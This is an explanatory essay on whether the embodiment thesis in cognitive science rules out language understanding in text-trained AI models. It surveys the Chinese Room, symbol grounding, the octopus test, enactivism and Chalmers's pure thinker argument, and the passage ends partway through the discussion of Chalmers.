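# Does the embodiment thesis settle whether text-trained AI systems can understand language?

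## What the embodiment thesis claims, and what text-trained systems are

According to the embodiment thesis, linguistic meaning depends on bodily interaction with the environment. The thesis developed in cognitive linguistics, a school that treats the patterns of a language as evidence about how its speakers think in general, and psychologists and neuroscientists later turned it into hypotheses about the brain. On this view, a person knows what "cup" and "kick" mean partly from having held cups and kicked things. The thesis bears on artificial intelligence because a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can learn to produce fluent English from text alone, without ever having held a cup. If meaning depends on a body, such a program may be producing sentences it does not understand.

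Whether that follows is a matter of what "depends" means, and proponents of the thesis do not all use the word in the same sense. Most of them were also writing only about humans.

### Metaphor and the moving body

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson gave the thesis its best-known form in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) and developed it further in *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999). They start from ordinary speech, in which people constantly and systematically talk about one thing in terms of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, in its original 2021 version, gives the example of an adult explaining an election to a child who already knows what a foot race is. The adult says that the candidates are runners, that one may have started too fast and could burn out, that another is trying to trip up a rival, and that somebody will turn out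 to be a sore loser. Lakoff and Johnson call this kind of mapping a conceptual metaphor. It gives the child colourful vocabulary for elections and also a way to reason about them, by reasoning about races.

The child may have learned the concept of a race through another metaphor, but people can't learn every concept that way, because each metaphor relies on a concept they already have. They must acquire some basic concepts in another way, and Lakoff and Johnson trace these to the experience of moving a human body around. Their main example is "up". Humans stand erect, so almost every movement a person makes changes the body's up-down orientation, keeps it or has to allow for it. The concept of a race rests on an equally simple pattern, in which a body starts in one place, travels along a path and arrives in another. Cognitive linguists call such a pattern an image schema. *Issues in Grounded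 Cognition and How to Solve Them* (Friedrich, Fischer and Raab, 2025) describes image schemas as primitive regularities that people extract from dealing with their surroundings. On this theory, a limited number of image schemas, under a limited number of transformations, yields the rest of a person's concepts. The vocabulary of understanding also comes from bodily experience, as when English speakers say that they "grasp" a point or that it slips away from them.

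Lakoff and Johnson infer only that a creature with a different body would have different concepts. In their example, a spherical being could not develop some human concepts, but this doesn't mean it would have none at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that no spherical beings are available for testing, so the claim remains speculation. Text-trained models may be the closest thing to one found so far. The encyclopedia also doubts that metaphor is a problem for the view of the mind as a computer, because a metaphor applies the content of one concept to another, and that view is about processing content. If so, the body enters the argument only with basic concepts such as "up" and "path". The thesis then depends on whether these can come only from physical experience. The regress argument shows only that they must come from something other than metaphor, which need not be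 physical experience.

### Comprehension as simulation

In 1999 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou reached a similar view through perceptual symbol systems, his theory of how the brain stores concepts. He argued that mental symbols retain traces of the experiences that produced them, so that thinking of a lake reactivates some of the visual, auditory and motor activity that occurred in the brain during earlier encounters with lakes. The older view in cognitive science was that the brain stores concepts as amodal symbols, whose form has nothing to do with the sense through which the information arrived. The word "lake" is amodal in this way, because it neither looks nor sounds like a lake and any other string of letters would have worked as well.

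Barsalou (2020), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Grounding Cognition*, uses pizza as an example. Each time someone eats pizza, brain areas for its look, taste, smell and feel become active, as do areas for the actions and rewards of eating, and association areas link this activity into a pattern. Over many pizzas, the patterns build up into a network that serves as the person's concept of pizza, which Barsalou calls a simulator. When the person later thinks about pizza without one present, the network produces a simulation, which partially re-creates the earlier activity in a way that suits the occasion. The network can generate indefinitely many versions of pizza, rather than storing a fixed definition.

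Applied to language, this is the claim that comprehension is embodied simulation. In *Embodied Semantics*, Casasanto (2022) finds three versions of it, all from 1999: one by Barsalou, one by the neuroscientist Friedemann Pulvermüller and one by Lakoff and Johnson. In his example, when a person meets a cat, information flows from separate brain areas for sight, sound and touch into areas that combine and store it. When the person later hears the word "cat", the flow runs roughly in reverse. Which parts of the simulation run depends on context. A sentence about a white Angora, a breed with very soft fur, may set off activity related to touch and stroking, while a sentence about a black cat dashing across a road may bring in areas that handle motion. He leaves open whether understanding "our drummer is a cool cat" involves simulating the animal. The simulations he describes are mostly unconscious,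 so listeners need not picture a cat, and psychologists have had to look for the simulations in reaction times and brain scans.

### Causal, constitutive and universal readings

A body might matter to meaning in several ways. On the causal reading, humans acquire word meanings through bodily experience. Reinboth and Farkaš (2022) are close to this reading in *Ultimate Grounding of Abstract Concepts*, where they separate grounding, their term for how concepts first get their meaning, from embodiment. On the constitutive reading, the word meanings a person has acquired consist partly of sensory and motor representations. An entry on the embodied mind in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains the difference with a car. The motor is constitutive of the car, while fuel is only causally relevant to driving, since a car with an empty tank is still a car.

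Neither reading mentions machines. A text-trained model, meaning a language model trained only on text, didn't learn "lake" by swimming in one. But if the thesis makes only the causal claim, the model might have learned the meaning another way, much as a person can learn the layout of a city from a map without walking its streets. The constitutive reading is a stronger challenge, because it implies that the model lacks something that human meanings contain. It doesn't follow that the model lacks meaning altogether. Octopus blood, for example, has none of the haemoglobin that carries oxygen in human blood, but uses haemocyanin instead.

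The embodiment thesis rules out understanding in the model only if it is read universally, as the claim that no possible system can grasp meaning without a body or senses. That reading needs the extra premise that nothing else could serve the function that sensory and motor representations serve in people. Brain scans of people cannot establish this premise, however many are collected.

Lakoff has come close to committing to the universal reading. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Brains Think*, a report on his keynote address in Amsterdam, quotes him as saying "You can only have meaningful thought through connections to the body". Taken literally, that covers everything that thinks. But he had just been telling the audience about the connections between their own brains and bodies, so "you" may mean only humans. *The Neural Mind* (Lakoff and Narayanan, 2025) likewise opens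 with a chapter on what it takes to create human thought. It is safest to say that Lakoff firmly holds the causal and constitutive readings and sometimes talks as if he held the universal one.

Barsalou states the constitutive reading more cautiously. In his recent entry on grounded cognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he writes that states of the sensory and motor systems make up mental representations "at least significantly", and that language also plays an important part. He extends the claim to other animals, and counts it in his theory's favour that human and animal minds would then work in roughly the same basic way, but he makes no claim about machines. He doesn't much like the word "embodied". In 2020 he complained that some readers wrongly take it to mean that the body must be active whenever a person thinks, and added that the body is only one of several things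 that ground cognition. Casasanto also adopts the constitutive reading, in a full form where simulations constitute a word's meaning and a moderate form where they make up part of it.

The standard philosophical reference work includes both the constitutive and causal readings. The current text of Dove (2021), in *Embodied Cognition*, dates from a substantial revision in November 2026. Its introduction defines the research programme by the idea that the body and its dealings with the environment "constitute or contribute to cognition". It also reports the critics' charge that embodiment theorists claim a constitutive role for the body when its role is merely causal.

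Friedrich and colleagues explicitly adopt the universal reading. They write that concepts must be grounded in sensory and motor experience to mean anything, and they apply this to ChatGPT by name, although their paper is about how people represent concepts and treats the chatbot as an illustration. On their account, the model calls an apple red only because "apple" and "red" turn up together in text, and red for the model is just whatever lies between apple, communist, sunrise and wine. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, reports a weaker claim from a group of neuroscientists, who argue that the next generation of AI needs a sense of embodiment to reason better and be safer. One can accept that as engineering advice and still think that today's systems understand a good deal.

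The constitutive reading has its own difficulty, even when applied to people. Philosophers distinguish a concept from a conception. The concept of a bachelor is an unmarried man, while someone's conception of a bachelor may include youth and a busy social life, which aren't part of the word's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that simulations belong to the conception. Knowing how the hand closes around a pan's handle might be something people associate with pans rather than part of the meaning of "pan", in which case a system without hands would lack only that association.

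### All concepts, or only some

The embodiment thesis also varies in scope, since strong embodiment holds that all concepts are embodied and weak embodiment holds that only some are. Words like "justice" and "democracy" are the reason to consider the weak view, because nobody can see or touch what they refer to. Barsalou resists the weak view, arguing that people ground abstract concepts in inner experience as well as in the outer senses. For example, someone who hears that there is a cup on the table simulates the scene, looks, and registers that the simulation matches what they see. Barsalou proposes that the concept of truth grows out of repeated experiences of matching. This account is ingenious, but it covers only one word. He grants that abstract concepts are hard for his approach and adds, fairly, that no rival theory has a satisfying account of them either.

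Other writers use the labels differently. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, weak embodiment involves only the brain's own sensory and motor areas, while strong embodiment also involves the rest of the body, including posture, gesture and even the gut. *Coming of age*, a review of the neuroscience of word meaning by Meteyard, Rodriguez Cuadrado and colleagues, grades theories by how much of a word's meaning is sensory and motor. At one extreme, sensory and motor information plays no role, so damage to those systems should leave word meaning intact. In secondary embodiment, the core of a meaning is amodal but directly linked to the senses, so damage should do mild harm. In their version of weak embodiment, sensory and motor information is part of the meaning itself. At the other extreme, understanding a word is a full simulation. Meteyard and colleagues conclude that the evidence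 supports neither extreme. Friedrich and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most widely accepted view is a hybrid one, in which people have both modal and amodal formats and use whichever suits the task.

The scope of the thesis matters because a text-trained model's deficit, if it has one, may vary from concept to concept. On a weak view, the model might miss much of the meaning of "lemon" but little or none of the meaning of "mortgage". Barsalou also allows that representations built from language may play a central role in human thought, which would give people and text-trained models at least one resource in common.

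Meteyard and colleagues also place Latent Semantic Analysis, a method from the late 1980s that computes word meanings from text, at the wholly unembodied end of their scale. They judge it unsupported as a theory of how humans represent meaning, but that judgment doesn't establish what a machine built along those lines can or can't do.

### How a model learns from text

Latent Semantic Analysis rests on the distributional hypothesis that words occurring in similar contexts have similar meanings. Linguists had proposed this by the 1950s. In an invented example, "cat" appears 12 times near "fur", 9 times near "vet" and once near "motorway". For "dog" the counts are 10, 12 and 2, and for "lorry" they are 0, 0 and 14. Each word's counts form a vector, or list of numbers. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely they point in the same direction, with 1 being a perfect match.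 It is 0.97 for cat and dog and 0.07 for cat and lorry. The program calculates the similarity between "cat" and "dog" from the counts alone, without being told that cats and dogs are animals. The real method applies the same principle to thousands of words and contexts, then compresses the table of counts.

A modern language model gets its vectors by prediction instead of counting. Software cuts the training text into tokens, which are whole common words or pieces of rarer ones ("haemocyanin" would probably break into several). Each token in the vocabulary gets a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, initially random. A neural network, a long chain of adjustable arithmetic, then combines the vectors for a stretch of text, such as "The black cat dashed across the", into a probability for every token that might come next.

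Then the training program compares the prediction with the token that really came next. Say it was "road", and the network had given "road" a probability of 0.25. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −ln p(actual next token | preceding tokens)

Here the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If the network had given "road" a probability of 0.5, the loss would have been 0.69. The program works out how a slight change to each adjustable number, including those in the token vectors, would alter the loss, then adjusts them all slightly in the direction that lowers it. This stage of training consists entirely of repeating these steps over trillions of tokens. Afterward, the network writes by producing a probable next token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

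The distributional hypothesis explains why this gives the vectors any order. "Cat" and "dog" call for many of the same continuations, since cats and dogs both dash across roads and go to the vet. The network lowers its loss by treating the two words alike, so their vectors end up close together. But to predict well, it also has to treat "cat" differently when the word means an animal that purrs and when it means a person who plays the drums. A token's vector therefore changes from layer to layer as the network incorporates context, so the picture of "red" as a point somewhere between "apple" and "wine" fits Latent Semantic Analysis better than it fits a current model. What else a network builds in order to predict text is an empirical question that the training method doesn't settle.

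The recipe does determine the input: a text-trained model receives only tokens. The distributional hypothesis is a claim about which words are similar in meaning. Embodiment theorists and their opponents disagree about whether a system that has all these similarities thereby has the meanings.

Few leading systems in 2026 are still trained only on text. Developers also train most of them on images, which makes them multimodal models, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. McNulty describes ChatGPT as multimodal. The purely text-trained model is now mainly a test case, but it still matters most for the thesis because it is the clearest example of language without senses or limbs.

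### Four senses of "understand"

"Understand" has at least four senses in this debate. The most modest is using a language competently, which includes answering the question that was asked, following an instruction, and noticing that two sentences contradict each other. The second requires words to refer to things, so that when a model prints "Paris", the word is about the city and is not only a token that tends to follow "the capital of France is". The third is having concepts organised as human ones are, so that the concept of a lemon is close to that of a lime, and sourness is about as important to it as it is for people. The fourth is the felt experience of grasping a meaning, as when someone gets a joke.

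Settling one of these does not settle the others. For instance, the constitutive reading of the thesis bears most directly on whether a model's concepts are organised as human ones are, since a system with no sensory representations may well organise its concept of a lemon differently. It gives much less reason to expect the system to use the word "lemon" clumsily.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. The survey did not define "understand". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Respondents had also guessed how their colleagues would answer, and their guesses averaged 49%, so on average they expected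 a nearly even split. Agreement rose to 67% for a multimodal model, with access to images or to data from sensors and motors.

The poll ran in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out, so its results are dated. They cover 327 people, about 5% of the researchers who qualified. About 58% of the respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association, and Americans were about twice as likely to agree as Europeans (61% against 31%). In a sample with fewer Americans, less than half might well have agreed. Michael and colleagues also deliberately left "understand" undefined, and told respondents to answer according to how they thought the community should use the word. Many complained that this made the questions harder, though only 3 to 5% rejected any of them as ill-posed. Some who agreed may have had competent use in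 mind, and some who disagreed may have been thinking of reference or felt experience, in which case they weren't contradicting each other. The 16-point gap between the two kinds of model is easier to interpret, because whatever each person meant by the word, a fair number thought that pictures, sensors or motors would make a difference.

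## Arguments that words alone cannot give meaning

The best-known argument that a computer cannot understand language is older than language models and has little to do with bodies. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. The rules pick out Chinese characters purely by shape and tell him which shapes to pass out of the room when certain others come in. The people outside call the incoming shapes stories and questions, and the outgoing ones answers. Eventually the rules are so good that his answers match a native speaker's, but to him the characters are still squiggles. The argument of this Chinese Room is:

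1. By following rules about shapes, a person who knows no Chinese could answer questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker.
2. That person would still understand no Chinese.
3. A computer running the same rules has nothing relevant that the person lacks.
4. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

Searle was writing about a 1970s program that answered questions about stories, but he meant his argument to cover any program. He grants from the start that the machine uses language competently. Part of what he says it lacks is reference, since the man in the room doesn't know that one of the squiggles stands for hamburgers. Another part is felt experience, since readers are supposed to imagine being in the room and understanding nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, complain that Searle never explains what he means by understanding.

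The usual objection, called the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. But Searle is inferring that nothing in the man understands Chinese because the man doesn't, and inferences from a whole to its parts often fail. For example, a house that isn't made of glass can have glass windows.

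Searle also finds it absurd that a man plus some bits of paper could understand anything. It does sound absurd if one pictures a clerk with a phrase book, but running a language model by hand would take far more work. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has over 100 billion adjustable numbers, and producing one token takes roughly two arithmetic steps per number. At one step a second, the man would need more than 6,000 years per token. It is hard to see why anyone's intuitions about that process should be reliable.

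The robot reply, which is to put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, is more important for the embodiment thesis. Searle says this would add nothing. Some of the symbols reaching the man would come from the camera, and some of the symbols he sent out would move the limbs, but he wouldn't know that and would go on matching shapes. So if the Chinese Room argument works, it also works against computers with bodies. Searle attributes understanding to the physical and chemical powers of brains, and allows that Martians made of different stuff might have it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his broader target is functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, regardless of what it is made of.

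### The dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked a narrower question, which he called the symbol grounding problem. He asked how the symbols inside a machine could mean anything without a person to interpret them. In his example, as Coelho Mollo and Millière retell it, a learner who knows no language has only a comprehensive Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters the learner looks up leads only to more strings.

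1. A learner with only a dictionary can connect words only to other words.
2. To know what words mean, a learner has to connect at least some of them to the things they stand for.
3. So a learner with only a dictionary cannot find out what any of the words mean.

Harnad's argument is about reference. He asked whether the symbols have meaning, leaving aside what it might take for the machine to understand them. He was also more hopeful than Searle. He raised the problem only for symbolic AI, the older, rule-based kind, and proposed to solve it by combining such systems with neural networks.

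Language models aren't quite in the learner's position, because they are neural networks whose vectors reflect how people use words, while the characters in the dictionary are arbitrary shapes. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this difference but argue that vectors raise a similar problem. The fact that people use "cat" and "dog" in similar ways doesn't obviously make either vector about an animal. They nevertheless use theories on which reference doesn't require a body to argue that some text-trained models can overcome the problem.

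### Direct and indirect grounding

Harnad (2025) applies the problem to ChatGPT in *Language writ large*, an edited conversation with GPT-4. He thinks that ChatGPT doesn't understand, and that nobody knows how it does so well without understanding.

Harnad distinguishes two ways of learning what a word refers to. Suppose someone is shipwrecked on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them toxic. The castaway eats them, sometimes falls ill, and gradually learns which colours, smells and textures mark the safe ones. Harnad calls this direct sensorimotor grounding. Animals and small children learn categories this way, without words. A second castaway could avoid the illness if the first explained what to look for. This is indirect verbal grounding, and it works only if the listener already knows what words like "spotted" refer to, from experience or from earlier descriptions.

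1. A description can teach a learner what a new word refers to only if the learner already knows what the words in the description refer to.
2. Descriptions cannot go all the way down, so a learner must ground some words directly, through the senses and action.
3. A text-trained model has no senses and cannot act on the things its words name.
4. So none of its words are grounded, even indirectly.

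The source of a description doesn't need grounding. A reader can learn about mushrooms from a textbook, even though the book has no experience of them. Harnad thinks of ChatGPT as a sort of enormous textbook, whose words have meaning for the people who wrote the training text and the people who read the answers, but not for the model.

Harnad rejects the obvious remedy of giving the model a camera and arms, so that it can ground some words directly and the rest through the definitions it already has. He says this is incoherent because grounding has to be built from the bottom up, and that attaching a camera to a list of objects would produce only a "toy" capacity. Bengio disagreed when Harnad gave the talk, saying that GPT models have another kind of understanding and that the methods behind them could be extended to sensors and probably to movement.

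Harnad's premises seem to me to leave room for Bengio's proposal.

These arguments require definitions to rest on directly grounded words, but they don't require a learner to acquire those words before the definitions. If someone memorised the Chinese dictionary and then learned what enough of the words stood for, by pointing and trying things out, the definitions would begin to mean something. Harnad can still object that this takes enormous sensory and motor skill, but that is a claim about how much skill is needed. As Coelho Mollo and Millière note, OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on images, so the model that Harnad treats as completely ungrounded was not trained only on text.

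### Passing for human, and feeling

Harnad uses two tests to describe how much skill he thinks a machine would need. T2 is the original Turing test, in which a machine must be indistinguishable from a person in written conversation. T3 adds everything people can do with their senses and limbs. Both require the machine to be able to pass with any normal person for a lifetime, so short contests count for little. Biever (2023) reports on an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either another player or a bot, and correctly identified the bots just 60% of the time. Harnad could fairly object that two minutes is too short, but no experiment of practical length could show that a machine had passed his version.

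Harnad thinks the Chinese Room works against a machine that passes T2 but not against one that passes T3. A person can carry out a chatbot's program by hand, but sensing and moving are physical processes that a person can't carry out just by following the robot's program. Searle, who imagined the man inside the robot receiving input from its camera, would disagree. They differ over whether the camera is part of the thing that is supposed to understand. If it is, the man is only one component of that thing, and the systems reply applies again.

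Even T3 leaves out something Harnad considers part of understanding, which is what it feels like to understand that the cat is on the mat. He admits that nobody can explain why a robot that passed T3 would need this feeling, but he recognises only the human kind of understanding, which is both grounded and felt. He therefore says ChatGPT lacks both reference and felt experience, though he grants that it has the practical side of understanding "to an astounding extent". Evidence that a model's words refer to things would not be enough to convince him that it understands.

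### Why models do so well anyway

Harnad offers nine factors that might explain the performance, and calls them hunches. Several rely on the fact that people whose words are grounded wrote the training text. Another is that, although the sentence "The cat is on the mat" looks nothing like a cat on a mat, the overall pattern of what people do and don't say across billions of sentences might resemble the world in some way. A model could detect this resemblance, but no person could read enough text to notice it.

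Another of Harnad's hunches draws on categorical perception. When people learn to tell two categories apart, members of the same category come to look slightly more alike and members of different categories slightly less alike. Neural networks don't perceive anything, but their internal representations show a similar effect. Harnad suggests this may help a model with categories it knows only from descriptions. He also borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's conjecture that some universal rules of grammar are limits on what people can think. If so, a model trained on enough text would pick up traces of those limits.

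Harnad believes that such factors narrow down what a model says without ever connecting its words to the world, though he has not tested any of the nine. This belief is hard to reconcile with his hunch that large patterns of sentences resemble the world. Earlier in the conversation, he says that if words resembled their objects, the resemblance would supply the link and there would be no grounding problem. If his hunch is right and models learn those patterns, he needs to explain why that resemblance supplies no link at all.

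### Using other people's grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures by the relationships between them, to argue that models avoid the symbol grounding problem without solving it.

1. Human writing has meaning because people experience the world and share norms for using words.
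2. A model learns from this writing, and people interpret its output, so it has no access to the world except through people.
3. Solving the grounding problem would require unmediated access.
4. So models circumvent the problem by using content that people have already grounded.

Like the dictionary, this mainly concerns reference, though Floridi and his co-authors also warn against attributing any understanding to models. Their framework compares two routes from a person's question to a set of claims about the world. For a question asked in situation h, P_human(h) contains the claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable written sources. P_AI(h) contains the claims that a reader would take from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

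P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

which means that every claim in the answer is also one that the sources support. Any other claim is a hallucination. If somebody asks about the colour of snow and the sources support only "snow is white", an answer that adds "snow at the poles is blue" contains one. By this definition a hallucination can be true by luck, and a mistake that the model shares with its human sources doesn't count as one.

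The mathematics that Floridi and his co-authors use describes hallucination precisely but doesn't establish their claim about grounding. Their diagram starts with an arrow for experience from people to the world, has no such arrow for the model, and leaves interpreting the output to the user. A critic who thinks that training on human text already connects a model to the world would draw the diagram differently. People also rely on one another's grounding. Almost everyone who uses the word "quark" knows about quarks only from what physicists say. Floridi and his co-authors can answer that people experience many other things first-hand, but then their argument needs Harnad's premise that some words must be grounded directly.

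### The octopus

Unlike these arguments, Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) predicts particular mistakes that a text-trained model will make. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. Intents concern things outside language. For example, the intent behind "Open the window!" involves an actual window.

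1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which concern things outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
3. Expressions alone don't carry enough information to learn which intents go with them.
4. So a system trained only on expressions cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that sort of thing, and A may be satisfied.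 Then an angry bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't help, because it would need to be able to map words onto real things.

The bear example extends the argument from reference to competent use. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. One of its five replies suggested punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, and another suggested strapping the sticks to one's chest. When they asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", four of the five completions gave a wrong number and the other gave none. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

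That prediction was wrong. In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière listed answering commonsense questions and solving simple maths problems among the abilities of models trained exclusively on text, such as GPT-3. Current models do much harder arithmetic, and when asked about the bear, they give sensible advice, such as not to run. Most current models have had other training besides predicting text, so one could say that the argument doesn't apply to them, but the claim about sums would still be wrong.

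Bender and Koller insist that the amount of text is irrelevant and that the octopus can listen for as long as it likes. Their argument therefore isn't answered by pointing out that the octopus had only two people's chatter to learn from, while models have read a great deal about bears. They thought that a system without meaning could keep up a conversation only by memorising infinitely many replies, but they overlooked how much a system can gain by working out the answer.

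Their own example of computer code shows how this can happen. They argue that a model trained only on Java programs could not learn what the programs do when they run. They concede that public code includes tests that give the correct output for a given input, but say that a learner would need special equipment from its developer to interpret them. But ordinary prediction may be enough to learn from these tests. If a test requires add(3, 5) to equal 8, a model that has learned to add will predict the 8 better than one that hasn't, so training rewards learning to add.

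Without the prediction, the argument still includes a claim about reference. The octopus has never seen a coconut and couldn't pick one out from a row of objects, and getting better at conversation wouldn't change that. Whether this stops its word "coconut" from being about coconuts depends on what reference requires. The premise that expressions alone carry too little information also remains open, and is partly a mathematical question. Bender and Koller's other explanation, that only A makes sense of the replies, has become weaker. It is plausible for "Cool idea, great job!" but much less so for instructions that produce a working spear.

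### Words as pointers to concepts

In *Word meaning in minds and machines*, the psychologists Lake and Murphy (2020) mainly ask whether language models are good theories of how people represent meaning. On their account, a word points to a concept, and the concept is linked to perception, action and the rest of a person's knowledge. When a friend says she can't come to a reception because of Fred, and that Fred is her dog, the word "dog" is enough to explain the problem because the listener knows that somebody has to feed Fred and let him out.

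1. People's word meanings are links to concepts, which connect with perception, action, goals and beliefs.
2. These connections let people describe what they see, choose words to suit their goals, follow instructions, understand new combinations of words and learn facts from what others tell them.
3. Text-trained models connect words too strongly to patterns in text and too weakly to everything else.
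4. So these models don't represent word meanings as people do.

This is mainly about whether concepts are organised as human ones are, although the five abilities are also forms of competent use. Lake and Murphy grant that models capture similarity between words fairly well, but think similarity is not enough. In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood reduced people's ratings of words to three scales, from good to bad, strong to weak, and active to passive. Someone could know a word's precise position on all three and still not know whether it was a noun or a verb.

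Lake and Murphy tested models of GPT-2's generation. Current models have some of the five abilities that Lake and Murphy discuss. They can interpret a new phrase such as "apartment dog" and use a fact that someone has just told them. They also follow written instructions well, although carrying out "Pick up the knife carefully" requires a hand. A text-trained model can't describe the scene in front of it because it receives no perceptual input, but a multimodal model can describe a picture. It is harder to judge whether models choose words to suit a goal. A model acting as an agent can book a flight from New York to Miami, one of Lake and Murphy's examples, but this doesn't show that it has anything like a traveller's desire to get there. Even a model with all five abilities might not have concepts organised as people's are.

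*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers 2024) condenses arguments of this kind into two premises and a conclusion: language models lack sensory capacities, genuine thought requires sensory capacities, and so language models lack genuine thought. The second premise is close to the universal reading of the embodiment thesis, and Chalmers rejects it. This summary fits some of the arguments better than others. The octopus has eyes and eight arms, and Searle's man has an ordinary human body. They lack a connection between particular words and particular things, so neither story shows that understanding requires a body.

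### Living bodies with something at stake

The enactive argument does make the body essential, and sensors alone would not be enough. Enactivists hold that minds arise from the activity of living things as they keep themselves alive. The philosopher Anthony Chemero defends a related view in *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied* (2023), as do the cognitive scientists Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann in *Large models of what?* (2024). Birhane and McGann argue that language is something people do together, and that no collection of text could capture it completely. In their view, language models lack three features of language: embodiment, participation and precariousness. A precarious being will stop existing unless it keeps acting to sustain itself.

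1. Things have meaning only for a being to which they matter.
2. Things matter only to a living body that has needs and can fail to meet them.
3. A language model has no such body, and nothing is at stake for it in what it writes.
4. So words mean nothing to a language model.

Cameras and robot arms would not meet this argument's requirement, because a robot that can see a bear is still not alive, so the bear cannot kill it. The requirement is stricter than Harnad's, since his T3 robot needs human abilities but doesn't have to be alive. The argument also doesn't fit neatly into any of the four senses of understanding. It is closest to felt experience, but it is mainly about whether anything matters to the speaker, and a model could use language competently even if nothing mattered to it.

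One weak reply is that models have something at stake because training changes them when they do badly. A model doesn't have to keep itself in existence, so a higher loss doesn't threaten it the way hunger threatens an animal. A better reply questions whether meaning always requires needs, since someone who has stopped caring whether they live can still understand a railway timetable. Enactivists can answer that this person's body still maintains itself, and that they learned to read as someone with needs. But this shows only how human readers come to understand timetables. To rule out every other kind of reader, enactivists need a further argument that bodily self-maintenance is part of understanding a timetable.

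## Whether a system without a body could think and refer

Experiments on people can support the causal or constitutive reading of the embodiment thesis, but a conclusion about text-trained models requires the universal reading, which covers every possible reader. Enactivists and others who start from human readers need a further argument to establish it.

Everything known to understand language has a body, but this doesn't show that understanding requires one, since the same reasoning would show that it requires a liver. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) makes the same point about intelligence in general, noting that all existing intelligent agents are organisms but that this doesn't show they have to be.

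Some of the best-known believers in the human claim rejected the universal one. Chalmers notes that Aristotle and Aquinas both held that human thought depends on the senses, but allowed that angels and God could think without them. He also cites a 2016 paper by Barsalou, who traces even abstract human concepts to experience, as allowing that AI systems might have amodal concepts. Barsalou's concession leaves open whether a machine with such concepts would understand anything.

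### Thinking without ever having sensed

Chalmers argues against the universal reading. He targets the sense-thought thesis, which says that, necessarily, any being that thinks can sense or once could. The thesis allows for people who lose the ability to sense and go on thinking. Chalmers also defines sensing broadly, which makes the thesis harder to refute. A being counts as sensing if it has inputs from the outside world, sensory experience, picture-like representations or awareness of its own body. He says his arguments work equally well if the ability to move counts too.

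A single possible exception would refute the claim that thinking requires the ability to sense. Chalmers calls such an exception a pure thinker, a being that can think but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna came close to describing one when he imagined a man who comes into existence fully grown, floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still be sure that he existed. The man isn't quite a pure thinker, though, because he has working senses that he isn't using. Chalmers knows of no human pure thinker, and thinks a child born without any senses would very likely never learn to think. His own example is an artificial system with no inputs or outputs that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and later proves that there are infinitely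 many primes.

1. Such a system is conceivable, at least at first sight.
2. Whatever is conceivable at first sight is possible, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.
3. There is no such reason in this case.
4. So a pure thinker is possible, and the sense-thought thesis is false.

The second premise needs its exception because things can have hidden natures. People could once conceive of water that contained no hydrogen, and then chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Thinking might similarly turn out to require senses. The arithmetic system would then be doing something that only resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that the concept of thinking is so tied to humans, and says a machine that schminked would be on a par with a thinker anyway.

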